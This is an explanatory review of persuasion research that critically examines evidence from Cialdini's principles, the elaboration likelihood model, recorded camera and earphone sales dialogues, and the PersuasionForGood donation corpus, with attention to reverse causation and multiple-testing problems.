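# Which persuasion strategies work: evidence from sales, donation, shopping and education studies

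## What counts as a persuasion strategy, and how its effect is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does by communicating with them. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied it for about a century, and computer scientists joined them when they began building dialogue systems (programs that hold a conversation) to persuade people. The persuader wants a decision to go a certain way, and the persuadee makes that decision. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) use these roles to distinguish persuasion from negotiation. Negotiators look for terms that both sides can accept, whereas a persuader tries to change one person's mind.

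Researchers study conversations like one that Wang and colleagues recorded between two strangers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The two typed messages to each other. The persuader first asked whether the other person was interested in protecting children's rights, and the persuadee said yes. The persuader then brought up the charity Save the Children, linked to its website, and mentioned that millions of Syrian children have grown up under the daily threat of violence. When the persuadee asked whether the persuader was connected with the charity, the persuader said no, but wanted to give it some of the payment for the task, which the research team would pass on. The persuadee offered to match that donation, and they settled on 30 cents each.

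The researchers labelled each of the persuader's sentences separately, because a single message often did several things at once. They labelled the link to the website as a credibility appeal, the line about Syria as an emotion appeal, and the remark about who would pass on the money as donation information. The persuader's own plan to give counted as self-modelling, which means setting an example for the persuadee to follow. They labelled the opening question as a "source-related inquiry", which is an odd fit, since the coders defined that label as asking whether the persuadee knows the charity. Researchers call this labelling annotation, and they call a collection of recorded conversations a dialogue corpus.

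A persuasion strategy is a recognisable type of appeal that a speaker can word in many ways. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents*, similarly define it as the use of techniques of expression to influence a persuadee's perceptions, opinions, attitudes or behaviour. Studies differ on what counts as a strategy and how to label it. Chen and colleagues include greetings, while Wang and colleagues, who use ten labels, leave them out. Wang and colleagues give "I will match your donation" as an example of self-modelling. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, relabelled the same conversations with a list of 41 strategies and give nearly the same sentence as an example of reciprocity. Neither label is wrong, but a claim such as "reciprocity works" is about the messages that a particular set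 of coders labelled as reciprocity.

### Cialdini's six principles and some neighbouring ideas

Published lists of strategies run from six entries to more than a hundred. The best-known short list comes from the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose 1984 book *Influence* starts from the thought that people have more information than they can handle and so fall back on rules of thumb. The rules usually serve them well, which is why a skilled persuader can exploit them. His six principles are:

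- Reciprocity, the urge to return a favour. A charity encloses a free pen with its letter.
- Commitment, the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done. "You told me children's health matters to you, so would you give a dollar?"
- Consensus, also known as social proof, which is the tendency to follow what many others do. "Most of your neighbours have already signed up."
- Authority, or deference to experts and officials. "Dentists recommend this toothbrush."
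- Liking, the readiness to agree with people one likes. A saleswoman finds out that she and her customer grew up in the same town, and brings it up.
- Scarcity, the pull of things that are running out. "There are two rooms left at this price."

The foot-in-the-door strategy relies on commitment. The persuader gets agreement to a small request and then makes a larger one. Coders can apply the label more broadly. Wang and colleagues' examples include a remark that even a little help counts for a lot, which makes the request sound small but doesn't contain a second request.

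Social comparison means judging oneself against others. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the idea in the 1950s. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) summarises his view that people check whether their opinions are right by looking at other people's, and grow more confident when others agree. People also compare their results, as when a student looks at the class ranking. Comparison with people who are doing better is called upward comparison, and it could plausibly either motivate the student or discourage them. Social comparison overlaps somewhat with consensus, but a ranking shows people where they stand rather than what others choose.

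Reactance is the resistance a persuadee feels when someone seems to be threatening their freedom to choose, an idea that goes back to work by Jack Brehm in 1966. If a salesman presses a shopper to decide within the minute, the shopper may leave without buying something he had meant to buy. Reactance gives researchers a reason to expect that some strategies backfire, which they could miss if they only ask which appeals help and by how much.

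### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced many contradictory results. An expert speaker made a message more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made it less persuasive in a few. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain these contradictions. They define elaboration as how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, and treat it as a continuum from no thought at all to fully weighing every argument.

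In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the effect of a persuasive message depends on whether a person is motivated and able to think about it. Personal relevance raises motivation, and so does "need for cognition", a stable taste for effortful thinking. Prior knowledge makes it easier to think about the message, while distraction and unclear wording make it harder. A person who is both motivated and able takes the "central route" and examines the arguments. Their attitude then moves towards the message if their own thoughts in response are mostly favourable, and away from it if those thoughts are mostly unfavourable. A person who lacks either motivation or ability takes the "peripheral route" and relies on a cue, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. If there is no cue, their attitude does not change.

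The same feature of a message can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to prefer the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may read and judge the reasons. A teenage non-smoker has nothing at stake and may only notice how many there are. For the teenager, the length of the list is a cue that could persuade even if the reasons were poor.

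Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, describes an experiment in which students read three strong arguments for raising tuition fees, three weak ones, or all six. Some believed that the proposal concerned their own university, others a distant one. Students who thought their own university was involved judged the arguments by their quality, while the rest relied on the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had already found a similar split, with involved students relying on the quality of the arguments and the others on the expertise of the source. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements in which either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product.

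The evidence for this is weaker than its place in the textbooks suggests. A large replication project, Many Labs 3, failed to reproduce a classic 1983 experiment on need for cognition and the quality of arguments. Petty and two co-authors then revised the procedure and obtained the effect. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, ran the revised procedure in nine places with 1,219 people. They also found the effect, but it was much smaller, and they could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one that had failed. The textbooks are probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is probably modest.

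The model's flexibility is also a worry. In a profile by the BBVA Foundation, which awards science prizes, Petty says the model's most distinctive feature is that the same variable can raise or lower influence, depending on how much people think. This explains the contradictory results, but it also means that almost any result will fit the model afterwards, unless the researcher established beforehand how much thinking people would do.

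When that condition is met, the model predicts that the more people think, the more the quality of the arguments should matter and the less the celebrity or the friendly tone should. A weak case should therefore do worse with engaged people than with people who are barely listening. When careful thought changes an attitude, the change should last longer, hold up better against counter-arguments and show more often in behaviour.

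### Four meanings of engagement

Unfortunately, researchers use "engagement" for at least four different things, and the model speaks directly to only one of them.

Consumer researchers usually have involvement in mind, meaning how much a shopper cares about a purchase and thinks about it. This comes closest to motivation in the elaboration likelihood model, but it also has several forms. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled earlier experiments and distinguished involvement that comes from a person's lasting values, from a stake in the outcome, and from concern about the impression one makes on others. A vegetarian choosing a restaurant, a commuter choosing a car and a guest choosing wine for the host may all care a great deal, but the same appeal probably wouldn't suit all of them.

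Researchers who analyse conversations tend to measure expressed interest. Petrova and colleagues had a language model score each of the persuadee's messages as 0 for not interested, 1 for neutral or 2 for interested. They scored the persuadee's mood separately, because someone can ask a curious question in a flat tone.

Other studies measure a strategy's effect on willingness to keep talking. In *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (Hentona, Baba and colleagues, 2024), customers chatted by text with a seller about earphones, then marked whether each of the seller's messages had a positive, neutral or negative effect on their willingness to continue the conversation. They separately marked its effect on their willingness to provide information and to accept the seller's goal, which was a purchase. Separate marks make sense because a customer may enjoy the chat without intending to buy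 anything.

In education, finally, engagement often means activity that a course platform can count, such as logging in or handing in exercises.

These measures differ in timing as well as content. Shoppers already have some involvement when they enter the shop. Interest and willingness to talk develop during the conversation, partly in response to the persuader, so they are poor measures of what the persuadee was like beforehand. Activity in a course is often the outcome the teacher wants to change. The claim that engaged people respond better is therefore unclear unless it specifies how engagement was measured.

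### From attitudes to costly actions

Researchers measure outcomes at four levels. The lowest is attitude, a person's general evaluation of a product, a charity or a course. Next is intention, then a small real action, and the highest is an action that requires substantial money, time or effort.

Hentona and colleagues measured purchase intention, a person's stated likelihood of buying, on a seven-point scale before and after the chat. The earphones were fictional, so even customers who decided to buy paid nothing. Wang and colleagues used a stronger measure, real donations. Participants privately typed in how much to give, and the money came out of their earnings for the task, though the donation in the conversation above was only a matter of cents. The strongest measures would be a monthly donation from a person's own bank account or a term of steady study.

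A change in attitude or stated intention only sometimes leads to a change in behaviour. Petty lists attitudes as only one of four influences on behaviour, alongside norms, habits and skills, and a person can come to think well of a charity without acquiring the habit of giving. Stated intentions can also reflect politeness. A shopper may tell a friendly seller that they would probably buy the earphones just to end the conversation pleasantly.

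### Association, reverse causation and odds ratios

In most recorded conversations, the persuader picks the strategy. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned who would persuade whom, but let the persuaders choose what to say. If conversations containing a certain appeal end in more donations, the association may exist because the appeal worked. It may also reflect reverse causation, in which the outcome, or an early sign of it, prompts the appeal.

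In the conversation about Save the Children, for example, the persuadee had already offered to match the donation when the persuader said that if the persuadee gave the full 30 cents, the persuader could hardly give less. The persuader later added that small sums mean a lot in poor countries. The coders labelled the first remark self-modelling and the second foot-in-the-door. Both occurred in a successful conversation and may have increased the amount given, but they cannot have caused the offer, which came before them. Petrova and colleagues raise the same concern about their own analysis, since persuaders may turn to reciprocity once the other person sounds willing, and to guilt once they sense resistance.

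A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. In 200 fundraising conversations, half the persuadees sound warm early on and half sound cool. Warm persuadees give 80% of the time and cool ones 20%, whatever the persuader says. The persuader offers to match the donation mainly when the persuadee sounds warm.

| Persuadee | Offer to match? | Gave | Did not give | Share who gave | Odds of giving |
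|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Yes | 48 | 12 | 80% | 4.00 |
| Warm | No | 32 | 8 | 80% | 4.00 |
| Cool | Yes | 4 | 16 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Cool | No | 16 | 64 | 20% | 0.25 |
| All | Yes | 52 | 28 | 65% | 1.86 |
| All | No | 48 | 72 | 40% | 0.67 |

The odds of giving are the number who gave divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Over all 200 conversations, 65% of people gave with the offer and 40% without it, a gap of 25 percentage points. The odds ratio is 1.86 divided by 0.67, or about 2.8, although people were only about 1.6 times as likely to give with the offer. The offer had no effect, even though these overall figures make it look powerful. When warm and cool persuadees are analyzed separately, the odds ratio is exactly 1 in each group.

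Splitting the table shows that the apparent effect is false because, in this example, the warmth came before the offer. The order is rarely so clear in real data. Petrova and colleagues average the persuadee's interest over the whole conversation, including messages sent after the appeal. If an appeal works by making people more interested, holding interest constant removes part of its real effect. But ignoring interest that was already there credits the appeal with an effect it did not have. Both problems can occur in the same corpus, and a conversation-wide average cannot separate them.

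A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the appeal by chance. If a coin toss had decided who received the appeal in the invented example, each group would have contained about 50 warm and 50 cool persuadees, about half of each group would have given, and the odds ratio would have been near 1. However, a trial of one matching offer directly tests only that offer, with that wording and in that setting, and gives only indirect evidence about reciprocity in general. It also measures an average effect, which can be near zero if the appeal wins some people over and puts as many others off.

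## Recorded conversations between salespeople and customers

Two Japanese teams have recorded conversations between sellers and customers and looked for features that distinguished the successful ones. One team studied spoken conversations about cameras, and the other studied text chats about earphones. In both studies, the sellers chose what to say.

### Three salespeople and camera A

*Construction and Analysis of a Persuasive Dialogue Corpus* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) describes 34 recorded conversations, about 340 minutes in total, in which three salespeople tried to sell a camera to 19 customers. The salespeople, aged 30 to 40, had all worked in an appliance shop. The customers, aged 20 to 40, were role-playing. The team first presented the work in 2014.

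Before each conversation, the customer looked through a catalogue of five cameras, picked a favourite and named the aspect that mattered most to them, such as price or performance. The salesperson didn't know these answers and had instructions to sell camera A to every customer. The customer could end the conversation at any time and could buy a camera, decline, or put off the decision. In *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System*, Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues scored the two parties' goals separately. The seller succeeded only if the customer chose camera A, while the customer rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 5, so a customer could be very satisfied with camera B even though the seller had failed.

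Hiraoka and colleagues labelled the utterances in two ways. The first label recorded the speech act, meaning whether the speaker was giving information, asking, answering, making a commitment, or telling the other person to do something. The second marked framing, which here means emotionally charged praise or criticism of a particular camera. Psychologists usually use the word for describing one fact in two ways, such as calling the same mince 75% lean or 25% fat. The coders noted which camera the seller meant, whether the words were positive or negative, and whether they addressed the main concern the customer had named beforehand. When one seller agreed that camera B was reasonably priced, the coders marked this as positive framing of camera B that addressed the customer's main concern, which was price. Another seller said that camera A performed like a single-lens camera and still fitted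 in a pocket. This was also positive framing, but it didn't address the customer's main concern, which was again price.

Two people labelled the framing again for *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2014). They agreed on whether it was positive or negative 96.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.903 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). That is very high, but judging whether framing is positive or negative is the easy part. Each coder had first picked out the framing sentences alone, and the 96.9% doesn't measure how often they agreed that a sentence was framing.

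Most of the talk was plain exchange of information, and about 30% of the sellers' utterances used framing. Speech acts were especially good at predicting satisfaction, and framing at predicting whether the customer chose camera A. The most useful predictors of satisfaction were how often the seller asked questions and made commitments. The most useful predictors of a sale were the length of the conversation, the customer's original favourite, and whether the seller had conveyed that a camera met the customer's main concern. Satisfied customers often had a seller who began by asking about their needs. Successful sellers tended to praise camera A while also recommending camera B.

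Some of these predictors have little to do with persuasion, so the results don't establish that questions please customers or that praise makes them buy. It was presumably easier to sell camera A to customers who preferred it from the start. Customers who are close to buying have more to ask, so a long conversation may result from interest instead of causing it. And a seller may recommend camera B because the customer has brought it up and is seriously comparing cameras.

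In one conversation, a member of a tennis club wanted a camera for travelling. The seller asked what kind of pictures the customer took, praised camera A's resolution, and said that the lens alone of a single-lens camera can cost 100,000 yen. The customer replied that A was a little expensive and B was better on price. The seller conceded this but said that B took worse pictures. By the end the customer agreed that A was reasonable for what it offered, but went home to think about it. Under the scoring rule, this conversation was a failure, the same result as if the customer had left after the first sentence.

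The sample is also very small. With only 34 conversations, a single correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant by a conventional test. Hiraoka and colleagues chose their predictors by stepwise selection, which tries many candidates and keeps those that improve the prediction, so some may have been kept by chance. The camera corpus is a good source of hypotheses, and the team used it mainly to build sales bots.

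### The person behind the chatbot

Hentona and colleagues studied how visitors to a shopping website respond to a sales chatbot. Recordings of conversations in shops would have been a poor guide because people talk differently to machines. The team therefore used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does the machine's work while participants believe they are talking to a machine. This lets researchers study how people behave towards a capable machine before anyone has built one. The method requires deception, and the team told the users afterwards that they had been talking to a person.

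When Hiraoka and colleagues tested a sales program, a hidden person did only part of the work. The customer spoke into a microphone on one side of a partition. The person on the other side classified what the customer had said and entered the classification into the program. The program then chose the next move, such as praising camera A, and retrieved six suitable sentences from the corpus. The person picked one, edited it if necessary, and had a synthetic voice read it out.

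In the earphone study, five people with sales experience played the chatbot after two hours of guidance that included writing scripts, practising and learning about the products. The 109 users saw a web page with three fictional wireless earphones, priced at 11,000, 22,000 and 33,000 yen. The seller always wrote first, and users could leave whenever they liked. Over about a month, the team collected one conversation from each user, for a total of 3,289 utterances. The sellers wrote 2,145 of them, nearly twice as many as the users.

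One user asked for good sound but said they didn't have much money to spend. The seller asked how much, and the user said 15,000 to 20,000 yen, or up to 25,000 for the right performance, so they could afford the middle model. The seller then asked what was wrong with the user's current earphones, and the user said they let in too much noise. The seller asked both questions before recommending anything.

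The study measured users' willingness to continue the conversation, give information and accept the seller's goal. Users rarely marked the seller's messages negatively on any of the three. For willingness to continue, 54.1% of the marks were positive, and the figure was similar for giving information. The share of positive marks was lowest for accepting the goal, so these users were more willing to talk than to buy.

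Purchase intention rose in 63 of the 109 conversations, or 57.8%. The team counted any rise on the seven-point scale as a success, even from 2 to 3, and counted users who started and stayed at 7 as failures. Most users were fairly well disposed at the start, since only 26 began below the neutral midpoint and none began at the bottom. The study had no comparison group that read the web page without chatting, so part of the rise may come simply from learning about the earphones.

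### Pleasing customers and putting them off

Hentona and colleagues then compared the share of each kind of mark in a conversation with the change in purchase intention. The shares of positive and neutral marks had almost no correlation with the change, but conversations tended to turn out worse when users gave a larger share of negative marks. Successful conversations had only about a half to a third as many negative marks as unsuccessful ones. The researchers conclude that sellers should worry more about not putting customers off than about pleasing them.

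If this result is right, it is a useful correction to lists of persuasion strategies, including Cialdini's. These lists mostly contain things to add to a conversation, and a seller who works through them could easily add something that annoys the customer. It would also fit with reactance, since one message that feels like pressure may undo the effect of several friendly ones.

However, the correlation has other possible explanations. The most obvious is reverse causation, in which a customer's resistance makes the seller push harder or keep asking questions, and the customer dislikes those messages. Users also marked the messages after the chat, when they already knew whether they wanted the earphones, so someone who had decided against them may have remembered a harmless question as pushy. Some users may be hard to please, and so both mark messages down and stay unpersuaded. Finally, five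 sellers handled all 109 conversations, about 22 each on average, so one clumsy seller could have received many of the negative marks and had many of the failures.

The lack of a correlation for positive marks is not very secure either. The team had told the sellers how users would rate them and asked them to aim for the best possible ratings, which probably left less variation than among ordinary sellers. In a sample of 109, a conventional test can distinguish a correlation from zero only if it reaches about 0.19, so pleasing messages could have a benefit too small for this study to detect. The advice to avoid off-putting messages is still sensible, if only because it is easy to follow, but the corpus doesn't establish that removing them would raise sales.

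### Early, middle and late

To see when the marks occurred, the researchers scored each positive mark as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, and rescaled every conversation to the same length. In successful conversations, the scores rose shortly after the start and again just before the end, when willingness to accept the seller's goal rose most. In unsuccessful conversations, all three scores fell at both points. In the middle, successful conversations also had fewer negative marks for willingness to give information.

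Based on this, Hentona and colleagues make a recommendation for each stage. Early on, the seller should make the user comfortable and build willingness, especially because the seller started the conversation. In the middle, the seller should ask probing questions about the user's needs while keeping the user willing to answer. At the end, the seller should recommend a product that matches those answers, which should make the user more ready to accept the goal of a purchase.

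This advice is largely about raising willingness, which is somewhat at odds with the finding that positive marks hardly mattered. Timing could explain the difference, since a pleasing message might help only at the start or the end, and an average over the whole conversation would hide that. But the late rise is weak evidence for the closing advice. Users who have just decided to buy will naturally mark the last few messages as having made them more willing, so the rise partly reflects the decision itself. The camera corpus gives some independent support to the advice about probing questions, although the seller's questions there predicted satisfaction, not sales.

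### Acted customers and real ones

Hentona and colleagues contrast their corpus with a phone-sales dataset that Abhisek Tiwari's team published in 2023, in which the shop has nothing that meets the customer's requirements and the seller recommends something similar. A related paper from the team, *Persona or Context?* (Tiwari, Saha and colleagues, 2022), describes how it produced similar conversations. Five English graduates worked in pairs, one as the buyer and one as the seller. The buyer imitated a persona from a survey of 100 people, with details such as age, favourite brand and personality type. The personality types have the same names as the persuasion strategies: credibility, logical, persona-based, emotional and personal. In the team's illustration, a buyer insists on a Nokia phone with 4 gigabytes of memory, but books a 3-gigabyte Nokia after the seller says the brand is reliable.

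*Reinforcing personalized persuasion in task-oriented virtual sales assistant* (Raut, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 1,031 conversations. The team produced 100 of them with the help of five phone retailers and hired five linguists to write the other 931. In the paper's example of a logical appeal, a customer wants a silver phone instead of a black one, and the seller responds with a list of features that includes a six-core Intel processor and a 15.4-inch screen, which are laptop specifications. Developers can use the conversations to train a chatbot to produce persuasive-sounding sentences. The conversations are close to worthless as evidence about what persuades people, because the writers decided when the buyers gave in.

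The earphone users reacted as themselves, but they weren't spending their own money. They earned 1,500 yen an hour for taking part, so even the cheapest pair would have cost them more than seven hours' pay. Hentona and colleagues say they can't tell how genuine the stated intentions were, and they plan a study in which users can actually buy. They also note that the results may not carry over to other products, prices or languages.

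Recordings of real sales involve no pretence. In *Putting persuasion (back) in its interactional context*, Humă, Stokoe and Sikveland (2020) examined cold calls in which salespeople tried to arrange meetings with potential business clients. They trace successful calls to specific things the salespeople did, and argue that researchers still know very little about how persuasion happens in everyday settings. The salespeople chose their own words, however, so reverse causation remains possible. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) combines a randomised test on live websites with 4.6 million commercial conversations, 17.4% of which have a known outcome. The study comes from the company whose sales agent it evaluates.

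## PersuasionForGood: a thousand conversations asking for a donation

The conversation between two strangers about Save the Children is one of 1,017 in PersuasionForGood, a corpus that Wang and colleagues collected over two months and published in 2019. Unlike the earphone shoppers, the two strangers had a little of their own money at stake. The corpus is about thirty times the size of the camera corpus, and researchers who study persuasive dialogue have used it repeatedly.

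### How the team collected the conversations

Each participant first answered 62 questions. Twenty-five covered the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and 23 covered moral foundations, meaning how much weight a person gives to concerns such as care, fairness and authority. Ten asked about broad values such as benevolence and achievement, and the last four asked about decision style (whether someone tends to reason through a choice or go with intuition).

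The team then randomly chose one of the two to be the persuader. The persuader received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, and had to ask the other person to give part of their task payment to the charity. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each had to complete at least ten turns, and the team encouraged them to continue until they reached an agreement. Afterwards, both privately entered a donation of up to their full payment and filled in a survey about their age, income and so on.

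Wang and colleagues argue that assigning roles at random helps remove any correlation between the persuader's strategies and the persuadee's character. Random assignment does stop pushy persuaders from choosing agreeable partners, but persuaders could still adapt their strategies to the replies they got, so reverse causation remains possible.

Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) donated, as did 424 (42%) of the persuaders. Because the roles were random, this gap of 12 percentage points is the only randomised comparison in the corpus. But it is a poor measure of the effect of being asked, because the persuaders had just spent a whole conversation arguing for the charity, and some had promised to give as well. A better comparison group would be people who saw the donation box without any conversation, which the study didn't include.

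The size of the gifts is less clear. Wang and colleagues report an average of $0.35, whereas Petrova and colleagues calculate $2.17 from the same 1,017 conversations. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with a limit set by the task payment, which was 30 cents in the conversation described earlier. Perhaps a few people entered more than they had earned. The 2019 analysis mostly avoids the problem because it only considers whether a persuadee gave anything.

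### Ten labels for 2,576 sentences

The team labelled 300 of the conversations. It found no strategy in 1,737 of the persuaders' 4,313 sentences, including greetings, thanks and the donation request that every conversation had to contain. The other 2,576 fell under ten labels. Seven are appeals, which try to change the persuadee's decision, and three are inquiries, questions that help the persuader build rapport and tailor what comes next.

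| Label | Example, in paraphrase | Sentences | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Your gift could help many young children. | 325 | Middle |
| Emotion appeal | This should make you angry enough to help. | 237 | Middle |
| Credibility appeal | The charity has excellent ratings. | 779 | Early |
| Foot-in-the-door | Just a dollar a day feeds a child for a month. | 134 | Spread out |
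| Self-modelling | I'm going to donate too. | 150 | Spread out |
| Personal story | My brother and I swapped birthday presents for donations. | 91 | Spread out |
| Donation information | The money comes straight out of your task payment. | 362 | Late |
| Source-related inquiry | Have you heard of Save the Children? | 167 | First three turns |
| Task-related inquiry | Would you like to know more about the charity? | 180 | Mostly early |
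| Personal-related inquiry | Do you have children? | 151 | Mostly early |

The positions mostly follow the natural order of the conversation. A persuader has to introduce the charity before giving reasons to support it, and has little need to explain how to pay until a donation is under discussion.

Some of the labels are puzzling. One of the two published examples of a logical appeal is "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today." This offers little argument, and it can't have caused a decision the persuadee had already made. The labels for inquiries also differ between studies. Wang and colleagues treat a question about past donations to charity as personal, but largely the same team treats it as non-personal in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up experiment with a donation chatbot.

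Four research assistants labelled the conversations. They coded ten independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme, then practised twice on five more. By then their agreement was above 0.70 for every label on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. That is respectable, but five conversations are very few, and at the rate in the table they would contain only one or two personal stories. The assistants then divided up the remaining conversations, so most labels reflect one person's judgement.

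### One significant strategy out of ten

The 1,285 participants filled 2,034 places, so many people took part more than once. Wang and colleagues kept only each persuadee's first conversation, which left 252 people from the labelled set. They then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each predictor, to see which strategies were associated with a donation.

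Only donation information had a statistically significant association with giving, with a coefficient of 0.31 (an odds ratio of about 1.36). Personal stories had a slightly larger coefficient, 0.36, but they were too rare to estimate precisely, and the result was not statistically significant. The other eight coefficients were between −0.11 and 0.11. These included emotional appeals, logical appeals and the very common credibility appeals, none of which had a detectable association with giving.

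One significant result out of ten is not much to go on. The conventional 5% level means that a strategy with no effect at all still has a 5% chance of looking significant. If none of the ten strategies had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.005. As Petrova and colleagues point out, the 2019 analysis made no correction. Donation information would not have passed. Wang and colleagues give it a single star, which in their notation means a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05.

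Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the association, if it is real. Step-by-step instructions may make it easier to donate, or people who already intend to give may be the ones who ask how. The second seems more likely, because donation information tends to come late, when many persuadees have presumably made up their minds. In the conversation about Save the Children, for example, the persuadee said that the persuader's plan to donate sounded great and asked whether the money would come out of their payment. The persuader said yes, and the coders labelled the answer donation information. Petrova and colleagues' list of 41 strategies has no close equivalent. The nearest label is "logistics", which they count as managing the conversation.

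The other nine strategies may still work, because a sample of 252 can easily miss a modest effect and most conversations mixed several strategies. The 2019 results do not show that explaining the procedure persuades people, and they give even less reason to think that emotional appeals don't work.

### Personality and the choice of appeal

The personality results about who donates are much more solid than the others. Using all 1,017 conversations, Wang and colleagues found that more agreeable people were more likely to donate, as were people who put more weight on caring for others. Both associations had p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after correction for the 37 coefficients in the analysis. Participants answered the questions about personality and values before the conversation, so it could not have affected their answers.

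Age, benevolence and a rational decision style were more weakly associated with giving. Wang and colleagues suggest that older participants may give more because they have more money, but income had almost no association with giving. These associations concern donors' traits and don't show whether persuasion worked, because agreeable people might have given just as readily if the persuader had only pasted in a link.

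Wang and colleagues also looked for interactions, where the association between a strategy and giving depends on a person's traits, which matters for designing personalised persuasion. They report that emotional appeals were associated with more donations among more extraverted people, though not on average. Personal questions were associated with more donations among more neurotic people and fewer among people who put more weight on authority.

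Each of these interactions has a plausible explanation, but they may be due to chance. Combining ten strategies with five personality traits, six moral foundations and two decision styles gives 130 possible interactions. By chance alone, about 6.5 of them should be significant at the 5% level, and the team found 11. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 11 or more about 6% of the time. A few of the interactions may therefore be real, but the results don't show which, and none was significant at the 1% level.

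Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results, but their conclusion recommends asking people who are more open whether they know the charity, even though the coefficient behind that advice was not significant. By the following year, much of the same team had apparently lost confidence in personalising appeals. Shi and colleagues had their chatbot use the same order of appeals for everyone, on the grounds that the 2019 study had found no significant interaction between appeals and personalisation.

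A later study seems to have found the same link between extraversion and emotional appeals. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) scored the persuadees' extraversion and the persuaders' appeals in the same corpus using linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. They found a moderate positive correlation between extraversion and emotional appeals, which they describe as consistent with the 2019 result.

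Wang and colleagues, however, found that emotional appeals went with more donations among extraverts, while the probes only show that emotional appeals and extraverted-sounding persuadees tend to occur in the same conversations. Two talkative people would produce that pattern even if neither donated. Jaipersaud and colleagues themselves advise against giving the finding much weight, because extraversion is hard to judge from text and their models often disagreed about it.

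### Promising and giving

The corpus records both what persuadees said they would donate and what they gave. Wang and colleagues looked at 236 persuadees in the labelled conversations who had agreed to donate. When they had to enter an amount, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised and seven gave more.

The published percentages don't match these counts. Wang and colleagues report 43%, 11% and 3% for the three groups, which would fit a total of about 205 people. They may have calculated the percentages after removing repeat participants. Based on the counts and the stated total of 236, 37% of those who promised a donation gave nothing and another 9% gave less than they promised. By either calculation, more than a third of the people who promised a donation gave nothing.

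Measuring persuasion by what people promise can overstate it. In the 300 labelled conversations, 79% of persuadees promised to donate, but only 148 (49%) both promised and gave something. The gap could easily be wider for larger gifts, since this donation was small, due within minutes, and came from money the participants had only just earned.

The design probably made it especially easy to promise a donation without meaning it. The team had encouraged people to keep talking until they agreed, so for a persuadee who had done the required ten turns, saying yes was a polite way to finish. The 2019 analysis doesn't compare how often each strategy led to promises that weren't kept. It does test personality, and more agreeable people seemed more likely to keep their word, but the association was not significant.

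### Teaching a program the labels

Human coders labelled 300 conversations, fewer than a third of the total, so a program that could label the rest would make much more evidence available. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on those 300, and it chose the right label for 74.8% of sentences. Always guessing the most common label, "no strategy", would be right 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues give this baseline as 18.1%, but that is the share of credibility appeals.

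The network also did better on common labels than on rare ones. Its macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed sentences and false alarms and gives every label equal weight, was only 59.6%. It often mislabeled personal stories as emotional appeals. It also confused foot-in-the-door with logical appeals, which is understandable because a remark that even five cents can help save a child is arguably both.

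Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding*, tried a range of newer models and improved the results modestly, reaching a macro F1 of 65.5% on the persuaders' sentences. Contrary to their hopes, letting a model learn which strategies tend to follow which made no difference, perhaps because persuaders don't follow strict rules about order. They also counted a conversation as successful if the persuadee agreed to donate, which would include the 88 people who then gave nothing.

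Large language models have not solved the labeling problem, partly because it is unclear which labels are correct. Jaipersaud and colleagues reduced the scheme to logical, emotional and credibility appeals, but GPT-4 and a human coder still agreed only weakly (kappa 0.33). Petrova and colleagues compared their model's labels with the 2019 human labels after merging both schemes into three broad classes (appeals, inquiries and everything else). Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.507), but this task is much easier than telling ten strategies apart.

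## What relabelling the donation conversations showed about guilt and reciprocity

The 2019 analysis had ten strategy labels and 252 usable conversations, too little data to say much about any single strategy. Petrova and colleagues had language models label all 1,017 conversations using a much more detailed list of strategies. Conversations with a guilt appeal ended in a donation far less often than the rest, and those with reciprocity did so more often. Both patterns are statistically solid, but it is doubtful that the appeals caused them.

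### Forty-one strategies and three language models

Petrova and colleagues built their list of strategies from Cialdini's principles, Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt's 1967 catalogue of ways to gain compliance, and work on fear, framing and emotional manipulation. A trial run showed that some of the 45 candidates were too similar to tell apart, so the team merged those, leaving 41 strategies in 11 categories. Nine further labels cover greetings, logistics and other ways of managing the conversation.

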